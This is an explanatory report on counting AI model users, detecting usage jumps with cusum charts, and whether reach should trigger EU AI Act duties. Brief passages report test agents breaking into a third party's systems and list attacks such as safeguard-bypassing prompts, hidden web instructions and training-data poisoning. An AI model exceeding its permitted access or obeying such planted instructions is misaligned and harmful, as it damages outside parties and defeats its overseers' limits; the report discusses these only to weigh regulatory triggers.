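The clearest false jump comes from a change of question in the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The survey used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which also covers tasks such as drafting emails, and 17.3% said yes.

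Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that the share of firms using AI grew 68% in the year to September, before the question's wording changed, which is a doubling time of 16 months. At that pace, the old question would have given about 10.9% in November, so growth accounts for roughly 0.9 of the 7.3-percentage-point rise and the new wording for the other 6.4. Treating the whole rise as growth would imply a doubling time of two and a half months.

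The later results fit this reading. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stays between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Even a steady rise from 17% to 20% over that period would mean a doubling time of about 21 months. Asking comparable groups of firms both questions in the same weeks would have been the most reliable way to connect the two series.

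A change in weighting can also create an apparent jump, even when the question stays the same. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. If one report gave the first figure and a later report gave the second, AI use would appear to have risen by almost 80%.

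Counts of AI users have the same problem. Sensor Tower reported one billion monthly users in May 2026, and OpenAI reported one billion weekly users in August. Between those two reports, on 31 July, OpenAI announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users". CTV News gives this figure without saying whether it is weekly or monthly. *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*, a Bulgarian news report from Business Novinite, says it covers all of OpenAI's AI products, including Codex.

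Anyone who read the three figures as one series would see no growth all summer. Mediasat makes a milder version of this mistake. It attributes the figure of 1 billion monthly users to OpenAI itself and says the company has since moved to weekly figures, although OpenAI had been announcing weekly users for years. Comparing that figure with December's 1.2 billion weekly users would underestimate growth.

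### A cumulative sum chart, step by step

Even with a constant definition, use varies from week to week. An authority could wait for a week so unusual that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a smaller change may never produce one. It may instead produce a series of slightly high weeks. A cumulative sum (cusum) chart, which engineers use to detect drift in production processes, adds up these small differences.

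*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on statistical quality control, gives the standard procedure. Applied to weekly growth in a model's requests, it has four steps:

1. From a quiet period, estimate normal weekly growth and its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical week differs from the average.
2. Each week, subtract normal growth from actual growth and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the standardised reading.
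3. Add the reading to a running sum and subtract a fixed allowance, k. If the sum falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit, h.

As a formula:

new sum = max (0, old sum + standardised reading − k)

A common setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5. The allowance, k, keeps ordinary variation from building up, because only weeks more than half a standard deviation above normal increase the sum. It makes sense to chart growth rather than the number of requests, because the chart assumes a stable average and a growing model's request count does not have one.

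Suppose requests normally grow by 2% a week, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After the third week, true growth rises to 8% a week, fast enough to double use in nine weeks.

| Week | Growth | Standardised reading | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 8.0% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
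| 7 | 8.0% | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes in week 7, the fourth week of faster growth. By then use has risen 36% since week 3, compared with 8% in four normal weeks. The usual rule of three standard deviations would not have triggered an alarm in any of these weeks, because here it requires weekly growth above 11%.

The chart also gives a rough date and size for the change. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the change probably came soon after. The chapter's estimate of the new growth rate is the sum divided by the number of weeks it has been above zero, plus k, converted back into the original units. Here that gives 2% + 3 × (0.5 + 6.0 / 4) = 8%, which matches the true rate exactly because the example uses tidy numbers.

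### Detection delay and false alarms

Statisticians judge such a chart by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The chapter compares four methods: the cusum, a cusum with a head start (its sum begins at half the limit instead of at zero), the rule of three standard deviations, and a weighted average in which the newest reading counts for 20% and older ones count for progressively less.

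| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Single reading beyond three | Cusum | Cusum with head start | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (readings between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The cusum is much better than the single-reading rule at detecting small and moderate changes, but slightly slower for very large ones. According to the chapter, people often run both together for this reason. If a model's use triples in a week, any method will detect it at the first reading, so the delay depends almost entirely on how often the provider reports.

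With weekly data, one false alarm every 465 readings means about one every nine years for a single model. An authority watching 50 models would get one about every nine weeks. These figures are for a two-sided chart, which detects falls as well as rises. If the authority looked only for rises, it would get half as many false alarms, or about one every nineteen weeks.

False alarms arrive at irregular intervals. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL, half of them came within 255 readings, although the average wait was about 370. If 50 models together produce one false alarm every nine weeks on average, the chance of at least one in any four weeks is roughly a third.

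Whether that is tolerable depends on how often real jumps occur. Suppose the 50 models have four real jumps a year between them, and the chart catches them all. The two-sided chart would also produce between five and six false alarms a year, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. The one-sided chart would produce about three false alarms, so roughly two in five of its alarms would be wrong. With error rates this high, an alarm is a good reason to ask the provider for information but a poor reason to restrict a model.

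Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer while adding little delay in detecting a real jump. The figures for limits of 4 and 6 come from a standard approximation, again for a two-sided chart.

| Limit h | Weeks between false alarms, one model | Weeks between false alarms, 50 models | Weeks to detect a change of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 170 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
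| 6 | About 1,290 | 26 | 4.7 |

Each step up in h makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but adds only about five days to the delay. A limit of 6 looks better for an authority with few staff.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains that the allowance k should be half the size of the change one wants to detect. For a given rate of false alarms, a chart with this setting detects that change sooner than any other chart. The common value of 0.5 therefore suits changes of one standard deviation. An authority interested only in changes of two standard deviations would do better with k = 1 and a lower alarm limit.

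### What daily data would add

Daily data would cut the delay from four weeks to four days only if the change were as large relative to the noise in daily data as it is in weekly data. If the noise is independent from day to day, a daily figure has √7, or about 2.6, times as much noise as a weekly average. A change of two standard deviations in weekly data is then only about 0.76 standard deviations in daily data.

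At the common setting, a daily cusum would need about 17 days to detect it, compared with 28 for the weekly chart. But the daily chart would give a false alarm for each model every 465 days instead of every 465 weeks, so 50 models would produce one about every nine days. Raising the limit until false alarms are as rare as on the weekly chart lengthens the delay to about 23 days, which removes most of the daily chart's advantage. A weekly chart with a better value of k would remove nearly all of the rest.

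For large jumps, however, daily reporting would allow detection about a week sooner. A change of two standard deviations in daily data is equivalent to more than five in weekly data. The daily chart detects a change of this size in about four days. The weekly chart takes about 12 days on average, because an authority must wait for the reporting week to end and may need a second weekly figure.

The chart would perform somewhat worse on real usage data than these figures suggest. The run lengths assume independent, normally distributed readings, but people use work tools less at weekends, and one week of viral growth often follows another. An authority can avoid most of the weekend effect by comparing each day with the same day of the previous week. Consecutive high weeks are harder to correct for, and they make false alarms more frequent than the tables indicate. The best check is to run the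 chart on past data before relying on it.

A cusum also doesn't show why use has changed. It would have raised an alarm at once when the Census Bureau changed its question, so someone still has to check whether new definitions, bots or school terms caused each alarm.

New models are the hardest case because they have no quiet period from which to estimate normal growth. In the first week after a release, the growth factor can't be calculated because the earlier count is zero. An authority could instead compare the new model with previous launches, or look at how many people are using it. The head start can help when a company updates a model that already has a history. If a change of one standard deviation is already present when the chart starts, the head start at the common setting cuts the average delay in detecting it by 39%, from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and makes false alarms only slightly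 more frequent.

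## Whether use is the right thing to react to

Even an authority that can count a model's users and spot a jump needs a reason to act on it. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Harm grows with the number of people exposed.
2. A flaw in a widely used model causes failures everywhere at once.
3. Once people depend on a model, correcting it becomes costly.
4. Authorities need time to prepare, so they should start when use begins to climb.

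### Harm and the number of people exposed

For accidents, the expected harm can be written as a product:

expected harm = users × uses per user × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every million conversations, and each user has ten conversations a month. With 1 million users, this happens 10 times a month, and with 100 million users, it happens 1,000 times. Biased answers likewise become a social problem once enough people receive them.

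Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer compute as a trigger but accept that user numbers track the risk of accidents and, to some extent, of misuse. They add that more capable models tend to be more accurate and harder to trick, and that nobody has the data to say whether this outweighs their wider use. If a new model has ten times as many users as the old one but fails a tenth as often, the total harm stays the same.

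This objection is weaker when use of a single model jumps. If 10 million people start using a model within a month, its failure rate has little time to fall, so harm rises roughly in proportion to use. User numbers therefore show changes in one model's risk over a few weeks better than they show differences in risk between two models.

Deliberate misuse follows a different formula. If a share p of users would attempt a serious attack, the chance that at least one of n users does so is:

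chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person in every 10 million is such an attacker, the chance that a model's users include at least one is about 10% at 1 million users, 63% at 10 million and 99% at 45 million, the DSA's threshold. If a single attacker is enough to do the damage, a threshold that high would trigger a response too late. The formula also assumes that attackers arrive at random, but a determined one would probably sign up in the first week.

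### One flaw, many failures

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term monoculture for a market dominated by one or a few models, so that a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. It also warns of cascading failures, in which AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets set off one problem after another.

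*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how such a failure might start. An attacker could write prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, hide instructions on a web page that an agent will read, or plant malicious text in the training data. If hundreds of millions of people, firms and agencies use the system, one such attack could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if the model has no special ability to cause a catastrophe.

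The danger here comes more from concentration than from size. Suppose ten models share a market equally and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 1% of customers are affected per year, the same as if one such model had the whole market. But a flaw in that single model would affect every customer at once, while the chance that even five of the ten models have flaws in the same year is about one in 40 million, if their flaws are independent. Models trained on much the same web text may share flaws, so the real chance is probably higher.

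A model that 30 of a country's 40 banks rely on may matter more than one with 100 million casual users, but a count of users or accounts would not show this. An authority would need to know each model's share of a sector.

Concentration also makes repairs easier. A provider that runs the model itself can fix a flaw for all customers on the same day, which it cannot do for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

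### Dependence

The evidence that dependence makes correction difficult is weaker. Heim and Koessler expect people to rely more heavily on more capable models, which would make failures more harmful, but that claim is about the harm from failures, not how hard they are to correct. A firm that has built a model into its invoicing would have to test a replacement and perhaps retrain its staff, but a firm that reaches the model through an API can sometimes switch to a rival's by changing a few lines of code. Most applications on OpenRouter rely on a single model, but that doesn't show that switching would be hard.

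If intervening does more harm once people depend on a model, an authority should act early, because new users depend on it least. This favours a trigger based on the rate of uptake. Under a threshold based on a six-month average, the duties apply a year or more after the jump, by which time many users will have built the model into their work.

### Time to prepare

A low user threshold can give some warning. If use doubles every month, a model with 1 million users reaches 45 million in five and a half months. If it doubles every two weeks, the model gets there in 11 weeks. Either period is long enough to request information from the provider, but shorter than the nine months the DSA process took for ChatGPT after the counting period ended.

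*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason why some models may spread more slowly. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the number in the millions. If the model needs 100 times as much computation for each task, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The most capable systems could then be scarce and expensive at first, which would leave time to study them. But this would do little to slow the spread of a cheap new model that a company puts into a chatbot that already has a billion users.

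### Dangers that need few users

A model that could help one group carry out a serious cyberattack is dangerous even with a single user, and it can be dangerous with none. Heim and Koessler note that user numbers may not track the risk that someone steals a model before release, or the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test at the company broke into a third party's systems, and no customer was involved. A user threshold, however low, cannot prevent any of this.

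Two releases in 2026 show the problem. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that twelve organisations, including Anthropic itself, would use the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the company's reason was that the software industry needed time to prepare.

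Just over 50 organisations used the model, about half a percent of the AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users. A rate trigger with any sensible minimum size would also have missed it. In October, Anthropic launched three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, including access to a later Mythos model. Access to the riskiest abilities therefore depended on who the users were rather than how many.

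OpenAI restricted one ability of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's most capable "broadly deployed" model, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

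User numbers would have been misleading in both cases. Mythos Preview had very few users despite the concern about its abilities, while most of the people counted for Astra would not have access to its most worrying abilities. An authority would need a separate count for each level of access.

The number of users still matters once such a model is widely available, because safeguards sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With about five times as many attempts, Astra would therefore fail as often as Sol did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only the model's refusals, which are backed by further safeguards. But for any safeguard that fails at a fixed rate, the number of failures rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

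Some dangers need few users, so user numbers cannot be the only trigger. They could still be one of several, because the attacks on widely used systems that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe need no exceptional capability and could involve a model cleared by every test for such capability.

### Training compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. The figure is available early, and the company that supplies the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design. Filtering by compute also spares small firms, because training with 10^26 operations cost about $70 million by their estimate.

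Compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler rate user numbers as easy to measure and hard to manipulate, but less suitable as a first filter because they come too late. The rating for ease of measurement seems generous, given how hard it was to reconcile two counts of ChatGPT's users. Heim and Koessler do suggest combining the two measures, so that a rule also covers the most widely used models.

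Compute has since become a weaker guide. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out the compute used after the main training run, which was usually around 1% of the total. By 2025, industry observers put it at 10% to 20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Models also began to do more computation while answering. Ord offers a rule of thumb for the combined effect, in powers of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in computation at the time of use

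A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual computation, it could perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which is also above the American threshold of 10^26. The main limit is that many methods stop improving the answers beyond a certain point, although developers were quickly finding better methods.

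Smaller increases can matter too. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

A threshold could include this extra computation, but Ord warns that it would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. This kind of use has little to do with popularity. A model doesn't become more capable because a million people ask it short questions, but it might if one customer spends 10,000 times as much on a single problem. The difference would show up in tokens per task but not in the number of users.

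A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, up from about 30 in April 2025. For 10^26 operations, it forecasts 45 to 148 models, up from 2. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

The number of models the AI Act covers may differ from these figures, because some of the models may never be offered in the EU and companies that modify a model could add to the total. The forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

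One remedy is to update the threshold, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. Another is to use uptake to decide which of the 165 models to examine first, since most will probably never have many users.

### Tested capability

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute or user numbers do, and their results led OpenAI to restrict Astra before the public had access to it. But outsiders need access to the model and considerable skill to check the results. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence, and that a developer could choose tests its model will do badly on. Even tests chosen in good faith can be unreliable.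 When Astra got a perfect score on one cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI built another from more recent problems, in case the model had seen the old ones in training.

If a dangerous test result triggers legal duties, developers also have a reason not to look for one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out.

A model's abilities can also grow after it is tested. Goemans and colleagues describe how other companies add tools, instructions and teams of agents to a model, sometimes with results its developer did not foresee. Once someone has found a good combination, others can easily copy it. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess models after release as new techniques appear. A sudden rise in use would be a sensible time to do this, because more people are then experimenting with the model.

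### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than individual models. Their example threshold is $1 billion spent on advanced AI research and development, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. A company's budget changes more slowly than its models, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The rules could also cover stolen secrets and models that only the developer's own staff use.

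A developer might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and company law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at this level that evasion would be obvious. They concede that they have no very good solution to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models from smaller developers. Goemans and colleagues add that rules for companies work poorly for open-weight models, and that licences can protect established firms from competition.

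A threshold based on annual spending cannot detect a jump in use. A start-up that spends $200 million on research and releases a model that suddenly becomes popular would stay outside the rules. But a large developer would already be subject to them when it launched a model, so an authority would not have to measure use, make a decision and wait out a grace period before the duties applied.

| Measure | When the value is known | Who can verify it | What it misses |
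|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training, final afterwards | Companies that supply the chips | Extra computation at the time of use, popular models with modest training |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Skilled testers with access to the model | Abilities the tests don't bring out or that people add later |
| Developer's spending | Yearly, with plans known in advance | Auditors of the company's accounts | Smaller developers, many open-weight models |
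| Number of users | After release | Auditors with access to the provider's logs | Theft, accidents before release, dangerous early users |

### Whether user thresholds penalise success

Companies can complain that a user threshold penalises success. Suppose a careful developer has 50 million users and a careless rival has 5 million. A threshold of 45 million puts the heavier duties only on the careful developer.

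The reply is that duties should depend on impact. If the careless chatbot fails each user five times as often, the careful one still causes twice as much harm, because it has ten times as many users. The complaint is justified only when the ratio of failure rates is larger than the ratio of user numbers, so here the careless chatbot would have to fail more than ten times as often.

The complaint is stronger for a small company whose free product suddenly becomes popular, because even 50 million users don't fund an annual audit if none of them pay. Heim and Koessler rate user numbers as a weaker indicator of a developer's costs than training compute, so a user threshold is more likely than a compute threshold to catch a company that can't afford to comply.

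They also propose that, for any trigger, cruder measures of risk should lead to duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A company that crossed a user threshold would first have to notify the authority and answer questions. Audits and restrictions would follow only if a closer look at the model justified them. A company might still hold down its user count to avoid the questions, but it would have much less to gain from doing so.

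## Reach in the EU AI Act, and a proposal to count it monthly

The AI Act lets the European Commission consider a model's user numbers even if the model was trained with too little compute to meet the automatic threshold. But it is unclear whether wide use alone is enough for a designation, and the Act does not require regular reports on how many people use each model. A study for the Joint Research Centre proposes monthly reports of those numbers.

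### Designation below the compute threshold

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a law firm's copy of the text, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. A model also belongs there if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever amount of compute it used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attacks. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models in this category.

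Before making such a decision, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. In the copy published by Holistic AI, a company that helps firms comply with the Act, five of them describe the model: its parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and results in evaluations. The other two are the model's reach and its number of registered end-users. The only figure in the list is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, says it is unclear what would lead the Commission to designate a model, apart from business users and model size.

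The 10,000 firms need only have access to the model. If a cloud company with 50,000 business customers in the EU starts offering a model, the model could meet the threshold on the first day, before anyone has used it. A chatbot with 30 million private users and no business customers would not meet it. Meeting the threshold creates only a presumption of high market impact.

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, shows another limit of this power. Its largest version took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission could designate it because it might make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. However, the Commission would first have to accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model, and under its guidelines such models normally generate language,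 or images or video from text. The model behind a popular chatbot would easily meet this condition, but the Commission might still have to show that the model is unusually capable.

### Whether reach is enough

Under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A widely used model could therefore qualify without being especially capable.

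Article 3(65) is narrower. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition then lists reach as one way for such a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market. A widely used model can therefore meet the definition without harmful effects, but not without high-impact capabilities. If the definition conflicts with a recital, the definition should prevail, because articles are binding and recitals only help to interpret them.

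The better argument for designating models based on reach comes from Article 51, which is also binding. It refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and "or an impact" would add little if the Commission always had to prove capability as well. The "or" also appears in the Commission's FAQ. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, in a copy from PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

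Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. They discuss three possible meanings of "specific":

- Only the most advanced models have this type of risk. This would exclude many risks, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.
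- The risk comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it. Ordinary text generation would be enough, so widespread bias could count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad meaning, but conclude that the law requires a significantly greater risk, because it links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and compute. Suppose a two-year-old model with 60 million EU users gives slanted answers about politics. If the newest models are just as slanted, the risk isn't systemic on this reading, however many people use the old one. A model could even leave the category as it gains users, because newer models keep raising the standard for "most advanced".

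The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the Act's duties. Its safety chapter also assumes a narrow reach, with only about 5 to 15 providers having to meet the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether the Commission may designate a model based on user numbers alone. Until it does, a provider would have good grounds to challenge such a designation. The Commission would be safer if it could also show that the model's abilities were close to those of the most advanced models.

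### Who can start a designation, and how long it takes

Under Article 52, the Commission can start a designation only on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel for an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks, but if it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. If the experts first need data from a provider, at least a third of the panel must authorise the request, which the AI Office also has two weeks to process.

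Article 90 allows an alert if a model seems to pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or to meet the conditions for the systemic-risk category. But Article 52, which covers designation, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. An alert that reported only that a model had 50 million users might therefore not be enough for designation, although the Commission could take up the same facts on its own initiative.

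The European Commission's text of Article 52 contains no deadline for designating a model. The two-week deadline applies only to the AI Office's decision on whether to request information, evaluate the model or take other measures.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The requests covered security, outside evaluations, monitoring of models after release, copyright and training data. Mondaq does not list user numbers among the topics.

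As of December 2026, no designation under the AI Act based on a model's reach was publicly known. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so any such designation should eventually appear there. ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 depended on user numbers, but it was made under the DSA.

### What the Joint Research Centre study counts

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure reach. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

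The study defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot, upload a document for analysis or call the model through an API, but not those who read an AI-written article, scroll through an AI-arranged feed or receive an automated decision. If such indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would count toward every major model's reach, and the number would be useless for regulation.

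Because of this exclusion, if 200 recruiters use a model to screen 2 million job applications, the model's reach is 200, even though a flaw could affect all 2 million applications. The study's measure also doesn't account for where people use a model, so 500 users at a hospital count the same as 500 at a games company.

The definition is still better than Annex XIII's wording for detecting sudden uptake, because it covers people who use the model rather than firms that have access to it or people who once opened an account.

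### The argument from bias at scale

The study's main reason for counting users is bias. A chatbot influences what its users read and how they see an issue. Millions of answers slanted in the same direction could shift public opinion, even if a single one hardly matters. Röttger and colleagues give the examples of models that argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, favour American cultural norms or misinform people about climate change.

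Suppose a model changes the opinion of one in 200 users on a yes-or-no question, always in the same direction. With 10,000 users, it changes 50 people's opinions. With 40 million, it changes 200,000, which could decide a close referendum. If those 40 million users were split evenly among ten models with biases in random directions, the effects would partly cancel out, and the typical net change would be about 63,000 people (20,000 × √10). Models trained on similar data probably lean the same way more often than they would by chance.

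A model doesn't have to be advanced to have this effect. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that ordinary use is almost certainly already causing harm through bias. Advanced capabilities could do far more damage, but experts disagree about how likely that is.

The argument is plausible, but the study cites no measurements of how much a biased model changes its users' views. People may ignore the bias or hear other opinions elsewhere. Without such measurements, it is hard to say whether the danger becomes serious at 1 million users or at 50 million.

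The duties that follow a designation also fit this kind of harm poorly. Protecting a model from theft, for example, does nothing about its bias. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main systemic risks in the third draft of the Code of Practice all came from advanced capabilities. They still consider most of the duties general enough to help, because a provider could report on tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous abilities.

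The final Code has much the same emphasis. According to Hacker and colleagues, it specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will make them examine discrimination in practice.

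Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the EU should use reach at all. Doing so would place duties on more companies and could draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities. The authority would need staff who understand social effects as well as security. The law could also become more controversial in places where people see bias as a political matter rather than a safety problem.

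### Counting the users of one model

For each model, a provider would report up to three numbers a month:

- the number of registered users who sent the model more than N requests through a chatbot or other interface
- the number of IP addresses, which identify internet connections, that did so without registration
- the number of API users who made more than N requests to the model

The study defines the metrics for any period T, but describes monthly reports as frequent enough. N should be higher than 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Suppose 10 million people use a model in a month, of whom 3 million send one or two requests and another 2 million send between three and ten. The model then has 7 million users if N is 2 but only 5 million if N is 10, so whether it crosses a threshold of 6 million depends on the choice of N.

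Counting IP addresses is less accurate, because one person may use different addresses at home, at work and on a phone, while an office may share one address. For APIs, Röttger and colleagues prefer counting users to counting access keys or calls, since one user can create many keys and make millions of calls.

They reject publicly available figures such as downloads, Google searches, social media mentions, academic citations and news coverage. These reflect interest in a model, but they don't show how many people in the EU used it in a given month, or when that number fell back below a threshold. Closed models have no downloads to count, and the number of social media mentions is easy to distort.

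Surveys would not depend on the companies' cooperation, but the Act's rules apply to specific models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and many people know only that they used ChatGPT. An authority would also have to repeat a large survey every month. If 2 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people used a model, a perfectly random survey of 10,000 people would include about 44 of them. Chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6 million.

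### From monthly reports to a trigger

In the study, a provider is any organisation that makes a model available to users, whether or not it developed the model. The proposal has four steps:

1. Each provider counts the users of all its general-purpose models together. If the total is above a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands, it has to report.
2. Every month, it sends the authority a file with one line per model.
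3. The authority adds up each model's users across all providers.
4. It compares the total with a trigger threshold, probably in the millions.

Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of providers to exceed the reporting threshold. They base the threshold on users rather than revenue or staff because even a small company can serve many people. A provider would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold.

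If a model crossed the trigger threshold, the authority would treat its reach as one factor, alongside capability, compute and safety tests, in deciding whether to place it in the systemic-risk category.

Public data on the use of individual models is too sparse to set either threshold well. Röttger and colleagues therefore suggest that reporting begin several months before the authority sets the thresholds and any duties apply. The authority could then choose a reporting threshold that covers, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest providers.

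### One open model, three hosts

Suppose three companies host the same open-weight model, and the reporting threshold is 5,000 users. Host A runs a chatbot, host B sells API access and host C does both. Host B's API serves a tutoring app and 1,000 small apps with 900 users each. Some people use more than one of these services.

| Service | Users reported | People not yet counted in the rows above |
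|---|---|---|
| Host A's chatbot | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Host B's API | 20,000 | about 19,000 |
| Host C's chatbot | 800,000 | 500,000 |
| Host C's API | 5,000 | 0 |
| Tutoring app | 1,500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 1,000 small apps | 0 | 900,000 |
| Total | 5,325,000 | about 5,719,000 |

The reports count about 506,000 users twice. Of these, 300,000 use the chatbots of both host A and host C, and 200,000 use host A's chatbot and the tutoring app. The rest are host C's API users, who all use its chatbot too, and about 1,000 of host B's API users, which are really apps. The reports also omit all 900,000 people who use the small apps, because each app is below the reporting threshold. Together, these errors make the total 7% too low. If the trigger threshold were 5.5 million, the model's reported reach would be below it even though its true reach was above it.

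Röttger and colleagues consider the overall effect of double counting negligible. In this example, without the small apps, double counting would make the total about 10% too high. They are more concerned about APIs, where a single user can be an app with many users of its own, so they want such apps to report too. If the tutoring app did not report, the total would drop to 3,825,000, a third below the true number.

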